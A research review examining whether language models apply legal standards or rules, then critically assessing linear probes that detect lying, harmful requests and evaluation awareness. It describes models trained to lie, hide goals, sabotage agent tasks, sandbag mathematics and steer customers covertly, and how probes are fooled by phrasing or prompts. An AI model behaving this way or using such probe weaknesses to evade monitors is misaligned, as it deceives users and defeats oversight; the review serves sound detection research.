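Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The materials came from a real war crimes case (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The experiment varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while students who had done the same exercise resembled GPT-4o. Prompting the model to decide more like a human judge did not work.

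If sympathy is a cue and precedent is what the law makes relevant, GPT-4o did better than the judges on this test. But in passages that the bankruptcy judge Norton quotes, Posner and Saran argue that judges' readiness to depart from rules is a strength when following them would have bad results. They also argue that GPT must be the worse judge unless students are better judges than professionals. The first argument depends on whether sympathy led the judges to better outcomes, which the experiment did not independently measure. The second seems weak, because students could be better at ignoring sympathy and worse at nearly everything else.

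Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), bears more directly on rules and standards. It gave GPT-5 a problem that 61 federal judges had already faced, about which state's law governs a car accident. The older rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened, while the modern standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time under both. The judges made errors under both, and somewhat more under the standard, although the difference was not statistically significant.

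An "error" means a departure from the law as the researchers read it. Posner and Saran acknowledge that under a standard, such a departure may be an exercise of the judge's discretion. But discretion does not explain everything the judges did. Spamann and Klerman, who ran the original experiment, found in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (2023) that judges told to use the standard tended to decide by the old rule, so experienced judges also sometimes treat a standard as a rule.

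The judges' use of the old rule could be detected only if the rule and the standard sometimes gave different results. GPT-5 made no errors under the standard, so it was not simply applying the old rule. It might still have used another fixed formula, such as choosing the state where both parties live.

Identical answers across repeated trials cannot show whether a model applied the standard or a simpler formula. In a clear case, a model that applied the standard competently would also give the same answer every time. Identical answers are more suspicious in a borderline case, but even there a judge might have a considered view and repeat it each time. Changing facts that matter under the standard but not under the suspected formula would be more informative. For example, if the suspected formula looks only at where the parties live, a test could keep their homes the same and move their whole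 business relationship to another state. A decision-maker using the standard should then at least become less certain.

According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a 2026 lecture by Posner, models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, but not the motives and pressures behind actual decisions. This might explain why models look formalist. It would also mean they have seen many more justifications for verdicts than records of how judges reached them.

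### How much notice is reasonable

Reasonableness is a standard with no formula, at least in principle. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco surveyed 500 people and 26 models on 25 quantities, such as the reasonable number of weeks for a building delay. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount, and the rest gave the ideal amount. The models gave only the reasonable amount, 20 times each.

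When asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs, the models almost always said 24. Their answers also clustered at $50 for a permit to hold a demonstration and at 12 months for an agreement not to work for a competitor. Patel and colleagues conclude that models sometimes treat a standard like a rule. They may be right, but the landlord question gives no circumstances, and applying a standard depends on the circumstances. A better test would compare a landlord who wants to repaint with one whose pipe is flooding the apartment below, because a model applying a rule would answer 24 hours in both cases.

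Patel and colleagues also conclude that the models generally track human judgments and that no typical answer is wildly different, but some of their figures make this hard to accept. Asked how many days the government can reasonably detain an immigrant before deportation, people gave a median answer of 10 and models gave a median of 90. US immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a deportation order. If the models took their answer from this law, they were recalling a rule and reporting it as a judgment of reasonableness.

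*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for AI* (2025), however, examines how models sometimes disagree about applying the same constitution-style rules, the written principles that govern an AI system's conduct. Models' agreement on 24 hours may depend on having a familiar number to choose.

Arbel changed one detail of a story at a time to find which factors affect judgments of reasonableness. In one study, twelve models judged whether someone who had failed to take a precaution was negligent. Learning that most people take the precaution raised human participants' ratings by about 5 points on a 21-point scale, and raised the models' ratings by at most 2.6 points when each model played an assigned character. The cost of the precaution had no statistically significant effect on either group, although economic theories of negligence make cost central. Arbel sees this as a sign that models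 have absorbed how ordinary people think rather than repeating textbooks.

Common practice is a proxy for reasonable care. In a 1903 case that Arbel cites, the US Supreme Court said that what people usually do may be evidence of what they ought to do, but that reasonable prudence sets the standard. If everyone in a trade skips a cheap and effective safety check, skipping it can still be negligent. A model that follows custom as people do may therefore have learned a shortcut, and agreement with human ratings cannot reveal this because people use the same shortcut.

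Another of Arbel's studies deals more directly with deception. A shopper buys an item only to earn reward points, and the clerk lies about either what the item is or whether it earns points. People think the lie about points matters more to the shopper, yet they also think the shopper consented more in that case. Most of the nine models did not reproduce this pattern. That counts against them if the aim is to predict ordinary people's judgments, but it may not if the aim is to judge consent correctly, since the human pattern may be a mistake.

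### What verdicts leave open

At least three processes could explain why a model classifies the squawking parrot as violating the purpose of "no dogs" but not the service dog. It could work out which animals would disturb customers. It could combine the presence of a dog with the unpleasantness of the description. Or it could find the most similar case in its training data and adjust the answer. All three give the right verdicts on the vignettes tested, and would still do so with a new system prompt or a reversed scale.

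More vignettes can distinguish some of these processes. The sedated dog vignette separates the first from the second without examining the model's internals. For many purposes, this approach takes less work and is more convincing than a probe, and a researcher who has not tried it should be cautious about interpreting hidden states. But a model may use different processes for different cases and rely on the shortcut for most of them.

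Asking a model how it decided is not a reliable way to find out. Nunes and colleagues read a small sample of the text that reasoning models produced before answering. In that text, the models tended to argue from the rule's wording even when only its purpose had been violated, and they seldom mentioned the purpose. Yet the purpose reliably affected their verdicts. Posner similarly says in the lecture that the reasons an AI system gives may not be what motivates its decisions.

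Internal evidence could show that a model represents the fact that a sleeping dog will disturb nobody, even when an awkwardly worded question leads it to the wrong answer. Counting verdicts would not reveal this. Internal evidence could also show that a correct verdict depends on the adjective. Either finding would require a probe built on vignettes that vary the disturbance and the adjective independently.

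## Probes for lying and deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known deception probes in 2025. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, they present a true statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's own reply to each of two system prompts. The prompts are identical except that one tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. The researchers ignore the last five tokens of the reply, which leaves roughly "The blue whale is the". They take the hidden state of each remaining token at one layer and fit a probe to predict which prompt the model received. To score a new reply, they average the probe's output over the reply's tokens.

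Both copies contain the same reply, so the probe cannot use its wording to predict the label, as it could with the seller prompts. But the reply breaks off before it becomes true or false, so the training data contain no lies. The copies differ only in the instruction, and the probe learns whatever effect this has on the model's representations of later tokens. That could be an intention to deceive, the adoption of a dishonest character, or a record of the word "deceptive". In the ally and rival game of *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes built on this kind of contrast did not rank actual lying consistently.

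Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained another probe on short role-plays in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive. In one, an athlete with a swollen ankle wants to play in front of scouts, and the coach asks how the ankle is. This probe's training data does include lies, but only within stories.

The instructed-pair probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming in an evaluation, even though it was trained on fragments of general knowledge. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that sets the alarm threshold, and correcting it reduced the figure to 73.2%. According to Gupta and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also acknowledged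 that their probes can detect topics related to deception rather than deception itself.

### Jokes, rehearsals and translations

For test (b), Gupta and colleagues ran both probes on replies that have outward signs of deception but deceive nobody. In some, the model says false things openly, for example by sarcastically calling the Mona Lisa an unknown masterpiece or by playing a game called Wrong Answers Only. In others, it repeats someone else's lie as part of a harmless task, such as rehearsing a student's invented excuse or translating an employee's false claim to be ill. It also plays characters who believe false things, such as a 14th-century farmer who thinks the human eye can see evil spirits. Gupta and colleagues label all these replies honest, so any reply that a probe flags as deceptive counts as a false positive.

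The false positive rates ranged from 87% to 100% for sarcasm, wrong answers, counterfactuals and rehearsals, but were below 36% for translations, paraphrases and an alien visiting Earth. The role-play probe flagged 96% of the medieval farmer's replies, while the instructed-pair probe flagged 4%.

The high rates are good evidence that neither probe, at the threshold used, can tell deceiving someone from openly saying something false. They don't show how the probes would rank a sarcastic remark against a real lie, since a probe could flag both and still score the lie higher. But someone who relies on the flags would get false alarms either way.

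The low rates are harder to interpret. In the examples Gupta and colleagues print, the model adds its own comment to the translation and the paraphrase, and averaging over all tokens could let this honest text lower the score. The alien's sample reply correctly names Russia as the largest country, so a low rate there does not show that a probe recognises sincere error.

The farmer case is more informative because two probes that supposedly measure the same thing gave opposite results on the same replies. The role-play probe may react to characters in general. The instructed-pair probe might detect knowing falsehood, whether or not it fools anybody, which would explain why it flags sarcasm but not the farmer. Detecting knowing falsehood would be useful, but it isn't the same as detecting deception.

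### Both answers under one prompt

If honest and dishonest replies follow different system prompts, a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 replies from three models. Each model answered every question once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters. For example, a model says yes as the assistant when asked whether the Earth goes around the Sun once a year, and no as a "dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer". The researchers tested the probes on these replies, then tested them again with both answers placed under the character's prompt, so that the probes could not use the prompt to tell the answers apart.

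They also built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more likely. In another, the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief. In the third, truth conflicts with following instructions. For example, the prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, so that the false answer "[11]" follows the instruction and the true answer "(13)" does not.

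These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a high score means that the probe separates true answers from false ones:

| Probe's training data | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
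| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The instructed-pair probe's score fell from 0.862 to below chance when the system prompt no longer revealed the label. The score of the probe trained on DolusChat, a dataset of true and false replies to the same prompts, barely changed. The prompt never predicted the label in DolusChat, so relying on the prompt would not have helped in training. This makes it more plausible that the instructed-pair probe failed because the system prompt predicted the label in its training data.

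The probes did worse on the obedience test. Von Klinski and colleagues evaluated eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and eight of the nine versions scored below 0.4. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranked the characters' replies mostly the wrong way round. Truth and obedience are exact opposites in this dataset, so the DolusChat probe, which people would call a lie detector, scored 0.032 for truth and therefore 0.968 for detecting obedience to instructions.

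This may explain an example in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The system prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company, even by omitting information. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The standard instructed-pair probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because telling the truth went against the role. A probe trained with prompts about overt lies classified the answer correctly.

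The new probe learns from simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. Some of its training prompts order the model to answer falsely, which makes the true answer both disobedient and unlikely. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that this design makes the probe's perfect scores on the obedience and likelihood tests unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 is more informative, because the training data contained no flat-earthers or astronomers. The probe trained on true and false facts was built in much the same way, but with one fewer topic and no conflicting prompts, and it scored 0.885 and 0.105. Separating truth from obedience in the training data seems to help with kinds of cases that the training data didn't include.

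Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three conflict tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The dataset is limited to yes-or-no questions with clear answers, on which each character flatly contradicts established fact, so a probe could classify every answer correctly and still be useless for detecting half-truths.

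### Is a character's falsehood a lie?

The two stress tests define deception differently. Gupta and colleagues label a medieval farmer's false beliefs honest, but von Klinski and colleagues label a medieval physician's false beliefs lies, because they contradict what the same model says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They use this criterion because users see the same false content whatever produced it. So when the role-play probe flags a medieval character, that is an error under the first study's labels but correct under the second's, and no detector could do well on both tests.

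Under consumer law, whether an answer is misleading would depend on what the user understood. Someone who asks a chatbot to play a Ptolemaic astronomer is not misled by its answer, but a customer might be misled if a company has told its chatbot to play an astrologer and the customer doesn't know. Test (c) checks whether a detector's output reflects this kind of difference. The Boeing example changes the speaker's role, but neither stress test varies what the audience knows about the role.

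Smith and colleagues show that similar doubts affect widely used datasets. In MASK, a benchmark for honesty, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its posture and gaze, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. A probe that does well on MASK could therefore be detecting fiction or an obvious test rather than lying.

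A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. If Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, it wasn't lying. In another case, a user said that the right answer to a virology question would help build a bioweapon and asked for a single letter as the answer. Gemma 3 gave the wrong letter and then often explained that it had done so on purpose, so it may not have been trying to deceive the user. A better probe can't resolve these cases, because it is unclear whether the responses should be labeled as deceptive.

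### One signal or several

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* examines which choices most affect the performance of an instructed-pair probe. It compares 2,000 probes trained on Gemma 2 9B, varying the system prompts, the facts in the replies, the layer and the choice of tokens. The system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other factor explained more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

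The paper concludes that the probes detect deceptive intent and not content, because changing the facts made little difference. This is evidence against the probes depending on particular subjects. But the prompts differ in wording as well as in the kind of deception they describe, so probes that responded to the wording of the instruction would produce the same result.

The study also compared one general probe with probes for specific types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Averaged over ten datasets, the probe trained on the original prompts had an AUROC of 0.689, the best single alternative 0.721, and the best type-specific probe for each dataset 0.797. The last figure is too high because the researchers chose each winner after seeing the results. Some of the advantage is real, though, since the probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half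 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets, the matching probe beat the original for 12 of 16 known types.

These results could mean that each probe has found its own proxy, or that deception is a single standard whose different forms leave different traces in the model. Law gives some support to the second reading, since the same reasoning covered Kraft's ads about milk and Zauderer's ads about legal fees. Smith and colleagues expect simpler kinds of deception to run on separate mechanisms in a model. They compare this to a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack without any internal component for it. A model might therefore be able to apply the standard even if it has no single "deception direction".

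The probes also seem to detect fewer than 16 distinct signals. Those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. Probes trained on innocent contrasts, such as joking and protecting privacy, formed a separate group. This is some evidence that the deception probes respond to more than an unusual instruction.

Near misses within each type of deception would help to decide between the two explanations. A probe for concealment should flag a seller who hides a fault, but not a doctor who keeps a patient's records confidential. The artificial datasets were made by asking a model either to practise a type of deception or not to, which doesn't specifically produce near misses.

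*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports evidence that some probes track proxies. It tested probes on four unfamiliar kinds of lie told by a Mistral model. The ordinary linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.47, while probes trained and tested within each dataset averaged 0.93. On lies in which the model denies knowing how to do something hazardous, the ordinary probe scored about 0.14. If such denials were another form of deception with its own trace, a probe for other forms should score about 0.5, the same as guessing. The much lower score suggests that the probe responded to something that accompanies honesty in these cases. It might, for example, have scored the denials as honest because they resemble ordinary caution.

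### Models trained to lie

A model trained to output false statements may not be lying. It might believe them, or it might produce them by reflex, which Smith and colleagues compare to an opossum playing dead. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They therefore trained 13 new ones whose beliefs show up in the reasoning they write before answering. One believes that the user is a woman but denies it when asked. The belief also affects its other work. For example, it uses feminine word endings when it translates a first-person sentence into French.

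Cooney and colleagues first tested four detectors on 31 models instructed to lie about trivia. The prompts encouraged lying in 64 ways, including pressure and role-play. All four detectors worked better on more capable models. This is encouraging because it suggests that information about lying becomes easier to read as models improve.

The detectors did much worse on the 13 trained models. The instructed-pair probe's median balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked many lies above honest answers, but its threshold was in the wrong place. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A separate language model that read the reasoning text scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible there.

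Cooney and colleagues point out that this selection is hard to avoid. To confirm that a model is lying, researchers have to detect its real belief, so their test sets can only include lies that were detectable in at least one setting. They add that a lie detector might help auditors even if it picks up general misbehaviour, but they consider confident claims about what a model believes well out of reach for current methods.

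### A larger and more varied dataset

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), published a few months later, reports much better results. Its training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In a typical transcript, a model gives a true or false answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the model says yes or no. All four combinations of answer and reply occur, so "yes" is sometimes honest and sometimes a lie. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for length and the number of messages. This is close to a large-scale crossed design, though it covers only the cues they thought of.

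One test used software agents with a secret side task, such as an act of sabotage. After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and applied a probe to the hidden states around the answer. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that used only the agent's visible actions. The researchers labeled steps before the sabotage began as innocent, even though the agent already had its secret instructions, so a probe that detected only those instructions would have raised false alarms on these steps.

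In one experiment, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, and only one of them was lying. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts had the same structure, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. Cues in the visible text can't explain this result, but a different proxy might. The lying model had been through training that involved the goal, so the probe could be reacting to a familiar subject.

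In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but to behave normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, so familiarity with Bird Labs was not enough to set off the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model "believes", when talking to free users, that it has no hidden goal. That may be right about the speaker, but the free user has still been told that the model doesn't promote Bird Labs, when it does promote it to other people.

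The same difficulty arises with a model trained to underperform in mathematics. The probe scored only 0.63 on the model's denials. The researchers argue that the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal in that context, and the score rose to 0.93 when the prompt included an example of the behaviour. They used other tools to support this explanation. Without that support, any miss by the probe could be excused by saying that the model was sincere.

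Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's median AUROC was 0.908. A simpler method, which asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities of an admission and a denial, did about as well, with 0.913. For this task, the probe adds little to the model's own output probabilities. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, so more varied training data and larger probes may well have improved detection. But the two studies are not directly comparable, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the reasoning text.

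### Deception without an order to deceive

In ordinary use, nobody tells a model to deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Each system prompt described a situation and stated a fact, and the user then asked about the fact. Some prompts told the model to invent something or leave something out, while others only gave it a reason to.

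Luikham computed one difference-of-averages direction for instructed deception and another for spontaneous deception, as researchers do for steering. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions was 0.52 for invention and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The two kinds of deception seem to share a substantial part of their representation, but not all of it.

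Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred almost perfectly to instructed deception, with an AUROC of 0.999. In the other direction, the AUROC was 0.918. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe has to learn something more general, or that its noisier labels discourage the probe from relying on one setting. The gap may also come from aliasing, because a probe trained on instructed deception can rely on the instruction, which is missing from the spontaneous cases.

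The gap was much larger when the probes had to identify the type of deception. Those trained on instructed cases identified only 16% of spontaneous inventions and 39% of spontaneous omissions. This matters because much of the research relies on instructing models to deceive.

Luikham also changed the model's behaviour. Subtracting the instructed direction turned about 97% of spontaneous inventions into honest replies, compared with 35% for random directions, though the number of cases was small. The best directions for this purpose came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception scored only 0.604. So the position where a probe best detects deception may not be the best place to intervene on it.

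### Misleading with true statements

Most of these studies define their target as a false statement. That makes labelling easier, but it leaves out much of what test (a) covers, since Kraft deceived parents with a true statement about milk. *Telling FIBS* explicitly excludes statements that are misleading but true.

A few studies look beyond false statements. *AgentDecept* (2026) covers concealment and equivocation as well as falsification. Its falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the positive cases at a false positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. For all three types together, the detection rate was 35.9% at the 2% false positive rate. Falsification dominates the positive cases, so the combined figure is weak evidence of how well probing detects the other two. The hidden states also came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of Gemini. They are therefore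 closer to a reader's impression, which is what the Commission cares about, and can't directly show Gemini's intentions.

Luikham's results for omission are more encouraging. A probe trained on spontaneous cases recognised 77% of spontaneous omissions and 92% of instructed ones. But a language model labelled the spontaneous replies, and it sometimes counted a reply as an omission for leaving out part of the stated fact, even though the user had everything they needed. Under consumer law, leaving out a detail is deceptive only if the detail matters to the buyer. The probe may have learned partly to recognise incomplete answers.

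Smith and colleagues suggest making falsehood detectors more useful by questioning the model afterwards and checking its answers. The seller who mentions the garage inspection has said nothing false, but if someone then asks what the garage found, the seller has to admit it, refuse to answer or lie. This only works if the questioner suspects that something is missing, and a buyer who suspects that has little need for the detector.

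### Trade-offs, unfamiliar conduct and contested cases

Under test (d), a deceptive statement should still be judged deceptive if it benefits the listener. The white-lie and forgery probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* gave similar scores, which is weak evidence that a kind motive has little effect on what these probes detect. A proper test would compare the same lie with and without a benefit to the listener, keeping everything else the same.

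For test (e), the strongest evidence is that the FIBS probes worked on political topics they had not been specifically trained on. Models developed in China sometimes make false statements about subjects that are sensitive there, and every type of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. This shows that the probes can generalise to new subjects. It is weaker evidence that they can generalise to new ways of deceiving people, because the models were still stating falsehoods.

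Test (f) requires contested cases, but these studies largely lack them because researchers removed them. Moustafa and colleagues initially set aside omission and exaggeration because the ground truth is often unclear, though they later trained probes on each. In the political experiment, a language model rated each answer's deceptiveness from 0 to 100, and the researchers used only answers rated above 90 or below 10. The answers in between are the closest these studies come to a penumbra, and researchers could run the existing probes on them to see whether the probe scores are also intermediate.

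## What happens when format and wording change

Researchers can rewrite prompts to test whether a probe tracks content or phrasing. A probe that tracks content should change its output when an edit replaces the content but keeps the phrasing, and give the same output when an edit changes only the phrasing. Researchers have tried both kinds of edit on harmful requests, signs that a model is being tested, truth, and simpler tasks such as grammar. Many of the probes fail, although a few do clearly better than word counts.

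### Bombs and bread

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag malicious requests. They trained each probe on one set of malicious prompts, such as AdvBench, and one set of everyday prompts, such as Alpaca. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two sets.

The probes did much worse on malicious prompts from other datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B, trained on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions, caught only 0.4% of AdvBench. Random guessing would have caught about half, so something in these prompts must have led the probe to classify them consistently as benign. One possible reason is grammar, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of commands. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would label AdvBench's commands benign.

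To test the effect of phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o "clean" the malicious prompts by replacing the harmful content and keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, was 99.5% accurate on the original data but only 20.6% accurate on the cleaned prompts, and it misclassified the rest as malicious. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, changing the sentence patterns but keeping the harmless meaning, and accuracy rose to 96.0%.

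These results fill three cells of a crossed design:

| | Original phrasing | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Nearly all flagged | Not reported |
| Harmless content | 79% flagged | 4% flagged |

The bottom row is good evidence that phrasing strongly affects the probe. But the 96.0% doesn't show that the probe recognises harmless content, because it might classify almost any paraphrased prompt as benign. Results for paraphrased malicious prompts, the missing cell, would settle this. They would also provide test (a) from the legal cases, where the standard is met without the cue. For a safety filter, failing that test is the more worrying of the two failures. The poor results on other malicious datasets suggest that the probe would miss many paraphrased requests for bombs, but those datasets differ from AdvBench in more than phrasing.

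The cleaning is also flawed because the instructions asked GPT-4o for harmless words that sound or look like the harmful ones, such as changing "launder money" to "lauder clothes". A model might reasonably read "lauder" as a misspelling of "launder", so some of the flagged prompts may still have looked suspicious for a good reason. Paraphrasing may have removed these oddities along with the sentence pattern, which would explain part of the recovery.

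Wang and colleagues also ran test (b), where the cue is present but the standard is not met. They used the safe prompts from the XSTest dataset, which are innocent questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts.

### What a word count can show

Before these experiments, Wang and colleagues compared the probes with a much simpler classifier, naive Bayes, which sees only the text. It counts how often each word occurs in the malicious and the benign training prompts. If the two sets are the same size, its score for a new prompt is the sum, over the prompt's words, of

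log [ *P*(word | malicious) / *P*(word | benign) ]

and a positive total counts as malicious. Other versions count pairs or triples of neighbouring words, and all such sequences are called n-grams. The single-word version ignores word order entirely, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same score. Even so, accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%.

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes may rely on similar surface patterns. But the comparison shows only that the data contained a shortcut, not that the probes used it, since a probe that responded only to harmfulness would also score close to 100% on these prompts. The cleaned prompts and XSTest are much better evidence, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer on them.

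A low score for the word count would be more informative, but it would rule out only the cues that the word count can use. Suppose the seller prompts also included sellers who know the brakes are new and call them worn. Every deceptive prompt would then contain one "worn" and one "new", and every honest prompt would contain the same word twice. Each word would be equally common in both classes, so a count of single words could do no better than guessing. But whether the two words match would still predict the label perfectly, and a probe could rely on that.

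Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each prompt was malicious. The models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, which suggests that they understand harmfulness and that the probes don't use that understanding. That may well be true, since a model answering without training examples can't have learned the quirks of a particular pair of datasets. But the prompts came from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, where alarming words usually indicate harm. The prompts about the bread and the Python process would have been a harder test.

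### The same alarming words on both sides

XSTest also contains unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words as the safe ones. For example, it pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on both kinds and tested them on groups of prompts with different alarming words. Across four models, the probes had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.73. The hidden states therefore seem to carry information about harm that simple text features miss.

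The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on a second dataset, OR-Bench, which they had not seen in training. OR-Bench contrasts toxic prompts with prompts that sound harmful but were classified as safe by the benchmark's moderation. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.67 and 0.84, against 0.64 for the text classifier, and for the Llama model the gap was within the margin of error. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the safe prompts that sound harmful and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm.

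This reading seems fair, though "harmful" is an open-textured standard, and some apparent errors may be cases where reasonable people would disagree with OR-Bench's moderation. Training on XSTest breaks the link between certain alarming words and the label, but other cues may remain, and OR-Bench's prompts are written differently.

Using such a probe also requires a threshold, and one that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts.

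### Test or ordinary use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Developers care about it because a model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. Researchers usually look for it by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from messages people have sent to chatbots. The two sets differ in format as well as purpose, since many benchmark questions are multiple-choice.

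In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the format of prompts separately from whether they were tests or ordinary use. The tests in a casual format were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for conversational reasoning. For ordinary use in a test format, a language model rewrote chat messages from the ShareGPT collection as benchmark questions. The table gives the share of prompts that probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified as tests.

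| Prompts | Intended label | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of dialogues | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's classifications matched the prompt's format almost perfectly. When Devbunova had the chat messages rewritten in academic language without the benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, so it wasn't responding to a formal tone. Training on all four kinds of prompt reduced the false alarms from 94.5% to 7.2%, which shows that a crossed design can stop a probe from relying on a cue.

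Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept, but the probe could instead have learned which subjects ShareGPT users tend to ask about. Both kinds of "ordinary use" prompt come from ShareGPT, every "test" prompt comes from a research dataset, and a rewritten chat message keeps its subject matter. The probe could also have used length, because the dialogue lines were shorter than the rest. The held-back prompts came from the same sources, so testing on them can't rule out either shortcut.

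The perfect score on the dialogue lines makes a shortcut of this kind more likely. An opening line such as "Did you enjoy the concert last night?" gives a model no sign that it is being tested, and the label records only where the line came from. Devbunova acknowledges that these lines are a proxy. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as a test, even though researchers use both datasets for testing. Those prompts' resemblance to requests from real malicious users would not explain this, because the dialogue lines read like real conversation and the probe labelled all of them as tests. Training on some sources and testing on different ones would show whether the probe has learned more than where its prompts came from.

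### One task in thirty-six framings

Another way to remove the effect of the source is to present the same task twice, once as a test and once as ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a probe from 16 such pairs, matched in style, length and topic, and argues that this matching makes the probe unlikely to capture unrelated features. The matching rules out differences in topic, but the two versions still differ in the words that announce the test, and a researcher can choose those words in many ways.

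Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the choice of framing matters. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then paired each test framing with each ordinary-use framing around identical task text. For each of the 36 pairs, Noël subtracted the average hidden state under one framing from the average under the other to get a direction.

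Noël found that the directions were almost identical when the tasks changed but the framings stayed the same, with a cosine of 0.9995, but the cosine fell to 0.37 when the framings changed. A researcher who used only one pair of framings might therefore mistake the stable result for a reliable measure of evaluation awareness, and adding more tasks would not reveal that it depends on the framing.

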